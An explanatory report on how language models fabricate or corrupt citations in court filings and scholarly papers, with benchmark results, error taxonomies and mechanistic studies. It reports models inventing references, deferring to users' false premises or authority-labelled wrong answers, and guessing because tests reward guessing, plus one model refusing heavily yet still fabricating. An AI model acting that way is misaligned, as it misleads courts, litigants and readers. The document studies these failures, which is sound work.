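# Fabricated citations in court filings and scholarship: how user prompts, AI models and missing checks produce them

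## What a fabricated citation is and why courts and scholars depend on real ones

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision, article or other source that does not exist. A federal court in Puerto Rico discussed one in 2009, but they were rare until chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT let the public generate fluent, correctly formatted references on request. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had made up. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton University study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined their own searches with other public collections and identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Some came from lawyers and others from self-represented (pro se) litigants. Judges and academic authors have made the same mistake.

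Most writing on the subject calls these references "hallucinated", but the word also covers two other faults. A corrupted citation refers to a real source but has wrong details, such as invented co-authors or the volume and page number of another case. A misrepresented source is real and accurately cited but does not support the claim or does not contain the quoted words.

### What a citation does in court

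Courts in common-law countries, including England and the United States, decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that an earlier decision can have. It has theoretical authority if there is good reason to think the judges got the law right, and practical authority if the decision itself forms part of the law. Under the doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis*, later courts in common-law systems must generally follow a decision that has practical authority, even when they think the earlier court was wrong.

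A court's rank determines which other courts it must follow. A federal trial judge in the United States must follow the appeals court for that judge's region, or circuit, while decisions from other circuits are only persuasive. A precedent governs a later case only if the facts are the same in the respects that matter. Only the ruling on the disputed point of law is binding, not the judge's other remarks (*obiter dicta*), and judges seldom mark which part of an opinion is the ruling. The encyclopedia's example is a case in which a court held a manufacturer liable to someone made ill by a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer. That ruling could be read to cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless, so a lawyer has to read the whole opinion to work out which.

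A lawyer who cites a binding case is telling the judge what the law is. If the case does not exist, the lawyer is asking the judge to apply law that no court made. Liu and colleagues report that American courts have called this "an abuse of the adversary system".

### What a reference does in scholarship

No article binds later researchers, who may cite a paper in order to reject it. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, writes that scholarly references credit the people who had an idea first and let readers verify claims. Penders (2018), in *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing*, describes this verification as retracing an author's steps. A reader who consults the cited work can also judge whether the author used it fairly. This matters because an author can cite the same three papers as proof that a field is well studied or as the only exceptions in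 a neglected one.

The damage an invented reference does depends on where it appears in a paper. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) explains what references do in each part of a medical research paper. In the introduction, they show that there is a gap in knowledge worth filling. In the methods section, they show that a questionnaire or statistical technique has a tested basis, so a false one there casts doubt on the results. In the discussion, they support comparisons between the findings and earlier work. Ansorge's larger worry is that enough invented references on one point could create the appearance of a scientific consensus where there is none.

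### The parts of a citation

Martin (2012), in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation*, describes legal citation as a compressed language that lets a reader identify a document, find it and decide whether it is worth reading. Here is a typical American case citation, which Liu and colleagues use as their specimen:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The words in italics are the case name, made from the names of the parties. "997 F.2d 762" is the reporter citation. A reporter is a published series of court decisions, and this opinion begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series. The next number, 767, is the pinpoint (or "pincite"), the page that supports the particular statement or quotation. The parentheses contain the court, here the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, and the year.

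The reporter citation alone is enough to find the opinion. The court and year help a reader see whether the decision binds the judge in the current case, and the pinpoint saves a search through a long document. Martin compares a citation without a pinpoint to directions that name a city but no street address. Because all the parts describe one decision, they have to agree, and a mismatch is often the first sign that something is wrong with the citation. Decisions that were not published in a printed volume have a database number instead, such as "2019 WL 1396975". WL stands for Westlaw, a commercial service, and a litigant without a subscription may have trouble looking the number up.

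A journal reference works in much the same way:

Dahl, M., Magesh, V., Suzgun, M. and Ho, D. E. (2024), "Large Legal Fictions: Profiling Legal Hallucinations in Large Language Models", in *Journal of Legal Analysis*, vol. 16, no. 1, pp. 64–93, DOI 10.1093/jla/laae003

A citation to a journal article gives the article's authors, title, journal (with volume, issue and pages), year and DOI. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that the publisher registers for the article and that stays the same if the article's web address changes.

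Any of these parts can be wrong on its own. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test set for citation-checking software, sorts the errors by field. A title may have one technical term swapped for a related one, or be entirely invented. An author list may add a nonexistent name, omit a real one or be entirely invented. The venue may be a related journal, and the DOI may belong to another paper. *CiteAudit* scores the title, authors, identifier, venue and year separately, giving each 1 if it agrees with the authoritative record and 0 if it does not. It then multiplies the scores, so one mismatch is enough for the reference to count as fake. The matching is strict for titles but looser for the spelling of names, and it allows for changes of venue and year when a preprint (a version posted before formal publication) later appears in a journal.

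*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a survey of citations in computing-education papers, describes a reference that could pass a partial check. The title, venue and DOI all belonged to a real publication. The listed authors were prominent in the field, but they had not written that paper, or any paper together that year. A reader who followed the DOI would have found the error only by comparing the names.

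By the definitions above, that reference is corrupted. The survey counted it as hallucinated, and the *CiteAudit* rule would mark it fake. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which reports experiments on models that fabricate references, instead treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still leads to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real one. Published rates of "fake citations" therefore do not all measure the same thing, and comparing two of them requires first checking what each study counted.

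### Five ways a legal citation fails

For court filings, Liu and colleagues worked out five types of error from cases in which judges had discussed AI-generated citations.

| Error type | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | A database lookup |
| Name mismatch | A plaintiff's lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under the number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | A database lookup |
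| Wrong pinpoint | The supporting passage is on page 514 of the reporter volume; the citation gives page 511. | The full text, with official page numbers |
| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado put a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct in quotation marks and cited *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). The sentence is not in the decision. | The full text |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* (2007) for a rule that plaintiffs must prove the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The opinion says nothing on the point. | The full text, and a reader who understands it |

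The researchers constructed the pinpoint example. The real filing they give for that type differs slightly because the lawyer gave no pinpoint, and the Ohio court warned that it would disregard citations without one.

The division in the right-hand column comes from *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that accompanies the study. It is useful but not exact. Free databases have gaps, so a failed lookup is a reason to search further, not proof that a case is invented. Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers, and without them even a checker with the whole text cannot confirm a pinpoint citation.

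A citation to a case that does not exist is fabricated, while one that gives the wrong page or paragraph of a real case is corrupted. If the case name and number do not match, the citation is corrupted if the named case exists under another number and fabricated if it does not. Misquoting a source and misstating its content both count as misrepresenting it. One citation can combine several of these errors.

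Misrepresented content is the broadest of the five types and probably the hardest to judge. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for appeal is 30 days. An AI that answers yes can cite a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. But a neighbouring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the citation is accurate and on topic but doesn't support the answer. They also list cases where a filing misstates a source's authority, such as by presenting a dissent or a passing remark as controlling law. The quotation may match the cited page exactly, so a checker who only compares the text would miss the error.

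### Language models, memory and search

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next fragment is given the text so far, selects one, adds it and repeats. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program is good at predicting the text in an enormous collection of documents. This first stage of training produces a base model. If the text is a question, a base model may continue it with an answer or with more questions, because real documents contain both.

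Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions properly carried out and then towards answers that human raters or automatic systems score highly. This is called post-training, and the chatbots that lawyers and scholars use have been through it. Researchers can compare a base model with its post-trained versions, as Naboulsi did at several stages of the process, to see whether post-training changes how often false references appear.

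A model can produce a reference in two ways. It can recall one from memory, using only its weights, or it can use retrieval, in which software first searches a legal database or the web and gives the model the results along with the user's question. Retrieval supplies real documents to cite, but the search can return the wrong case, and the model can attribute to the right case a rule that is not in it. Taranukhin and Shwartz describe retrieval in legal research tools as reducing wrong answers without eliminating them. The model may also abstain by responding that it does not know or cannot find a source, which is the correct response when the case does not exist.

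### Three kinds of deference

A check at any of several points between a user's question and a filed brief would stop a false claim. When one gets through, it is often because of who or what it came from.

User deference, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is a model's tendency to accept what the user asserts or implies. Suppose a user asks why a judge dissented in a case where that judge wrote no dissent. The question contains a false premise, and a deferential model gives reasons for the dissent instead of correcting the mistake.

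Source deference is a model's tendency to accept a claim because the text it is given attributes it to an authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a short note endorsing a wrong answer to trivia questions. In one version, the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the answer. In the other, the note began "According to the verified source". In seven of the eight models tested, the verified-source note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had got right without it. In most of them, it overturned more correct answers than the user's claim did.

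The two tendencies also seem to be partly separate inside the models. In three model families with public weights, the researchers removed the internal signal associated with a source's endorsement, and agreement with wrong sources fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing the signal associated with a user's endorsement reduced that agreement far less. Training a model to resist pressure from its users may therefore leave it just as likely to follow a wrong document. The tests used trivia questions, not requests for case law, so the percentages should not be applied to citations.

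Deference can be reasonable, since users are often right and a good reference work is usually a better guide than a model's memory. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a similar test with multiple-choice questions, cautions that its results do not show that deference is always irrational.

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A lawyer shows it by filing a chatbot's list of cases without opening any of them, and a judge's clerk or journal reviewer may show it later.

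User deference and automation bias can reinforce each other. A lawyer might remember a Tenth Circuit decision from the early 1990s with a party named Shah, and type that into a chatbot. These details are partial recall, meaning the incomplete or uncertain details of a source that a user gives to a model. The chatbot might reply with *Aves v. Shah* and the right volume and page. It might equally invent a case with Shah in the name, the right court and a date in the right years, which would look to the lawyer like confirmation of the memory.

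The two main questions about fabricated citations are how much users' half-remembered or mistaken details drive fabrication, given that models also fabricate when nobody has misled them, and which professional safeguards work. The answer to the second probably depends on the type of error, since a lookup that exposes *Graham v. Nyquist* in a minute will not flag *Blackwell v. Eskin*.

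## How a language model produces a reference that does not exist

When a chatbot writes a reference from memory, each part depends on the user's request and on the parts it has already written. Training text is full of references in a few standard layouts, so the model learns those layouts thoroughly, but the particular paper or case may appear in that text only a handful of times.

### One invented reference, field by field

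Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzes an invented marketing reference. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, produced it in response to a prompt for recent papers on RFM analysis, which sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The prompt also specified the order of the details in each reference: author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages.

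The model first wrote four authors' names, Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. The first two come from a real study. Once the model has written one surname, names that appeared near it in the training text become more likely, whether or not those people wrote about RFM analysis.

The model then generated the year, 2010. A paper has only one correct year, but any year when people were writing about the topic is a plausible continuation.

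The title was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV stands for customer lifetime value). A real paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV", but the rest is invented and would suit almost any article on the subject.

A marketing journal is likely to follow a title like that, and the model generated the name of a real one, the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. It then added volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10, numbers that have the right form but don't refer to anything.

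A DOI shows the problem most clearly, although the prompt did not ask for one. The *Journal of Legal Analysis* article cited earlier has the DOI 10.1093/jla/laae003. The first part, 10.1093, is the publisher's code, and a model that has just written the journal's name could predict "jla". But it can't derive "laae003" from the title or the authors' names, so it has either memorized that string or makes one up.

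The probability of the whole reference is the product of the probabilities at each step, so every step can be a reasonable continuation even when the result is a combination that nobody published. The error comes from what the model has failed to learn rather than from the word-by-word method itself. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as predictions of the next word. A model with perfect predictions would write real references by the same method. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the task to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because the pictures follow a pattern, but no program can learn to read a pet's birthday from its photograph.

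### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about arbitrary facts, meaning those that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Even if the training text contains no errors, a base model that predicts text well must produce false statements about such facts at some minimum rate.

"Predicts well" here means that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A text generator is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. Base models tend to be calibrated because the first stage of training rewards accurate prediction.

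With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, the bound is:

rate of false statements ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (F ÷ H) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact. MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by n. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods of that kind.

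If a model trains on 1,000,000 documents, and 200,000 of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else, MF is 0.2. If there are also a million plausible falsehoods for every truth, the third term is 0.0003. The last term is 7 ÷ 1,000, or 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must then produce false statements at least 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1927 of the time, or about 19%. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the minimum would fall to about 4%.

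The share of facts seen only once estimates how much the model has not seen. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample turned up only once, about a fifth of the next batch will probably be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to statements outside its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, which are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

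The theorem assumes that no unseen statement looks much more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, and adds further lower bounds. The link with calibration has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), researchers deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, and the models produced fewer false statements.

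But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the bound only partly explains fabricated references to published work. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even an uncited article tends to appear on a CV, a university web page and several indexes. If few references appear only once, MF is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate the theorem implies. An obscure trial-court order that no later court cited might fit the assumptions better, but that is a guess.

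Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in a later version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They treat the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, apart from some small corrections. A model can misclassify a statement because it never saw the fact or because its internal representation is too crude to separate true from false.

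"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a crude representation: a 1980s program that predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the program cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind", however many examples it was trained on, because it uses only the words "out of". Modern networks use much more of the preceding text, but they store publication records far less reliably than a database does. A network that cannot distinguish a real title from a close imitation will sometimes write the imitation, even if the real title appeared many times in its training text.

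### Recall of heavily cited works

If crude storage causes the errors, a model should be more accurate on references that were repeated more often in its training data. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checking all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 cited real papers with errors, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi used a paper's Google Scholar citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appeared in the training text. Among the references that matched a real paper, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Recall began to improve markedly at about 90 citations. From about 1,250, the model could often reproduce a record almost word for word, including the 12 names in the author list of one well-known paper on image recognition.

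A citation count above the upper figure does not guarantee a correct reference. GPT-4.1 corrupted references to several papers with more than 3,000 citations, including one with more than 19,000. That paper was one of two by the same lead author with nearly identical titles, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". The model kept most of the authors but added the phrase "A Review and New Perspectives", which appears in neither title. Niimi calls this memory interference. The thresholds are also rough, because they come from 100 references generated by one model.

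Titles and first authors became more accurate at lower citation counts, while the list of co-authors and the journal name stayed almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. This may be because people often mention a paper outside reference lists by only its title and first author. The accuracy of the year had almost no relation to citation count. Niimi attributes this to the model picking a year when the topic was active. But the model may simply have copied the year from the prompt, which included a template with the year 2023. In all four errors that Niimi's paper compares with their originals, the model wrote 2023.

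Models seem to give more accurate references for well-known papers even when they can search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models web search and the titles and first authors of real papers, then asked for the full references. Accuracy across the fields of the reference was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for the most cited ones. They conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory, although search engines may also cover new papers less well.

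A model may have stored a rare fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four differently worded questions, without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out their reasoning.

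In those models, the share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The test did not cover references, and a page number has less surrounding text to help a model recall it than a fact in an encyclopedia does. Still, the results suggest that models sometimes invent a reference because they fail to recall a real one they have stored.

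### Which fields fail

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study that checks each field of a reference separately, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had nine models with public weights generate 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 or 15. They checked each field against OpenAlex, an open index of research, and gave doubtful cases to a second model with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them.

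Author names were the least accurate field for every model at every list length. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in lists of 15 for three of the models.

| Model | Authors | Title | Venue | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.1 | 40.2 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 8.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
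| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

These are mid-sized models without search, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. The order of the fields is more informative than the percentages, because fabrication rates vary widely between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found rates of 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models, and *GhostCite* (2026) found 14% to 95% across 13.

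An author list is hard to get right partly because it contains several names. A model that gets each name right 90% of the time, independently, will get a list of six right only 53% of the time. This also reconciles the result with Niimi's finding that models learn the first author early, since the other names can still be wrong. Years are easier to guess, because only a few are plausible for any topic.

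Qwen oddly scores higher for DOIs than for titles. Chen and colleagues infer that this model memorised an unusual number of identifiers. However, they look up each reference by its DOI first and then compare the other fields with whatever record they find, which may inflate the DOI score.

The first two references in a list were the most accurate, and quality fell sharply from the third onwards. A user who asks for 15 cases on a narrow point is probably asking for more than the model can recall. Citation style made no significant difference. In most comparisons, models retrained on the output of a reasoning system did worse than the versions without that training.

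Errors also tend to follow two patterns. Rao and Callison-Burch found that author, title and venue are often wrong together, when the model has substituted a different entry, while in other references only one field is wrong. A reader can catch the first kind of error by looking up the title, but the second is easier to miss because the reference still leads to the right paper.

### Why the model guesses

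None of this explains why a model that cannot recall a reference invents one instead of saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Under that rule, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Abstaining scores 0, so the expected score from guessing is never lower. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, naming a random date has an expected score of 1/365, or about 0.003. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

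Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to OpenAI, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned a point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

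The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above a threshold t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, which is better than abstaining. With a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

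Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects a simple safeguard. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, dropped from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, every model scored higher with the safeguard at every error penalty tested.

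This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but it does not measure how many fabricated references result. In a relevant comparison by Chen and colleagues, a base model got 2.3% of references entirely right in lists of 15 and its instruction-trained version got 3.1%, so the further training did little for recall. Because the prompts required a fixed number of references, neither version had a real chance to abstain, and the comparison cannot show which was more likely to guess.

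### Signs that a reference is false

A model can withhold its invented references only if something distinguishes them from its real ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for such a difference in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* by questioning models about their own output. They had each of six models generate 1,000 titles on computer-science topics and used exact-phrase web searches to decide which ones existed. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles did not exist.

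The researchers then asked the same model directly, ten times, whether the paper existed. They also asked it indirectly, three times in separate sessions, who had written the paper, and measured how far those answers agreed. The idea comes from police interviews, in which witnesses who did not see an event tend to disagree on details. In the researchers' example, a model confirms every time that a survey of communication complexity exists, but names a different set of authors each time.

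The standard measure of such a test is the AUC, the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen real reference as more credible than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. For GPT-4, the indirect questions scored 0.878, the best direct question scored 0.887, and a combination of both methods scored higher than either. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

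The method failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can therefore give consistent answers about a false title by attaching a familiar name to it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to confirm its own citation runs the same risk.

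Chen and colleagues instead examined a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every fragment of text it processes. They fed generated references back into Qwen2.5-32B and recorded the hidden states for each field. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from them whether the field was wrong. They used different topics for training and testing so that the probe could not succeed by memorising topics.

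A probe scored an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on, but only between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, on any other field. A probe that detects false author names is therefore nearly useless for titles or DOIs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently, with no general signal for "this reference is false". Part of the reason may be that the hidden states for surnames and digits differ in so many respects that a dividing line fitted to one set is of little use for the other. The probes transferred noticeably better between fields in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation is not universal.

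The probes' input also includes the hidden states from the field itself. They can flag an author list as the model writes it, but the experiment does not show that the hidden states contained signs of an error before the model began the list.

The researchers tested whether any of the network's neurons, the small units whose outputs each layer adds together, help to cause the errors. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million neurons of the type they studied. They measured how much each one contributed to its layer's output and selected those whose activity reliably predicted an error in a given field, which left between 30 and 224 neurons per field. They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of those neurons by four or switched them off. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of correct entries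 in the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | Neurons changed | No intervention | Amplified fourfold | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplification increased errors in every field. This is evidence of a causal role, but the researchers did not amplify random neurons as a control, so some of the effect could be general damage. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons deal only with titles. Still, the output kept its proper format in 99% of cases.

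Switching the neurons off helped much less. Titles and authors improved by about six percentage points, DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six references. The chosen neurons did better than the random ones in four of the five fields, but with so few fields the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The researchers tested the intervention on only one model and only on computer-science papers. It also requires access to the model's weights, which people using a chatbot through a website do not have.

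## How often models fabricate references, with and without search

The share of references that a model fabricates depends on the model, what the user asks for and what the researchers count. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. They counted 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 as fabricated, figures that Naboulsi repeats.

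Two later results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, are even further apart. When Liu and colleagues used a mid-2024 version to draft legal documents, 1.23% of its case citations were false. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o for references that had been removed from medical papers, and the model named a real paper with a working identifier only 47.1% of the time. The medical task was much harder to do from memory because the model had to find a paper for a particular sentence, whereas in the legal test it could choose which cases to cite.

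### A test of 26 models on biomedical papers

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, including cardiology, oncology and public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI or a PubMed identifier (an article's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research). The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. They gave 24,518 responses that the researchers could classify.

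A program looked for each title in four indexes, and the researchers reviewed every close match by hand. The results were as follows.

| What the model supplied | Share of responses | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A title that matches no indexed paper | 55.4% | Fabricated |
| A real title, but no identifier that leads to the paper | 12.0% | Corrupted |
| A real title and a working identifier, but a journal, year or author list that failed the check | 16.0% | Corrupted |
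| A reference correct in every field | 14.9% | None |
| A refusal | 1.7% | None |

The fabrication rate in these data is 55% if only invented papers count. It would be about 83% under a rule like the one in *CiteAudit*, which treats a reference as fake if any field is wrong.

Most errors in otherwise usable references were in the author list. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. The models typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. This fits Niimi's finding that models learn a paper's first author well before they learn the rest.

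Models that were almost equally good at naming real papers could differ greatly in how well they described them.

| Model | Real title and working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Correct in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of its references, the lowest rate among the models that nearly always answered. But about two thirds of its responses named a real paper and got some detail wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of completely correct responses, and 11 of the 26 models were completely correct less than a tenth of the time.

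One model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a lower fabrication rate than Sonnet 4.5, but only because it often refused. It declined 52.1% of the requests, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details, and fabricated references in 10.2%. Among the requests it did answer, the fabrication rate was 21.3%, which made its answers less reliable than Sonnet 4.5's. This suggests that it did not decline mainly the requests it would have gotten wrong, though the comparison is rough because the models did not all see the same passages equally often. Among the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3% of requests, at 14.9%.

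A model's size mattered more than whether its weights were public. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest produced the fewest references with a real title and a working identifier. These made up 13.1% of the references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% of those from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mistral's very small Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced none with a working identifier. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, fabricated 33.6%, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's two models with public weights fabricated 78.6% and 89.2%.

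The five models first released in 2026 did better than the rest, but still fabricated 35.3% of their references and got only 31.8% completely right. Part of their advantage may come from more recent training data, which can include papers published after the older models' data was collected.

The design probably makes these rates higher than an ordinary user would see. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was a fabrication they had found in print. The prompt still asked the model for "the" missing reference, which is close to a false premise, and some of those sentences may have no real paper that fits. The other 19 passages had real references, and the overall rate combines the two groups. A user who asks for a few good papers on a topic gives the model much more freedom.

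Invented references in published papers could end up in training data, and models might then repeat them. But when models fabricated references for the 50 passages, they usually invented new ones. The titles the models gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the printed fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

### Legal drafting with free versions of ChatGPT

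Most self-represented litigants are unlikely to pay for the strongest model, so Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free browser users at some time between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave each model the same 92 prompts, which asked for documents like those in which courts had found AI-generated citations. The models wrote over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked every one in CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, and Westlaw.

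A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reporter number. The count therefore includes some corrupted citations as well as fabricated ones. It leaves out misquotations and real cases cited for claims they do not support, so the total share of faulty citations must be higher.

The GPT-3.5 models had a fabrication rate of around 25%. The rate fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

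Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while for GPT-4o the figure was as low as 105. The reason GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-4o is unknown. Obscure cases are harder to recall, but that doesn't seem to explain the increase, because GPT-4o cited the widest range of cases of any model in the test and still made the fewest errors.

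These rates are per citation, and the risk of a false citation somewhere in a brief can be much higher. If a brief contains ten citations and errors are independent, a rate of 1.23% gives about a 12% chance of at least one false citation, and a rate of 6.57% gives about a 49% chance. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both chances lower.

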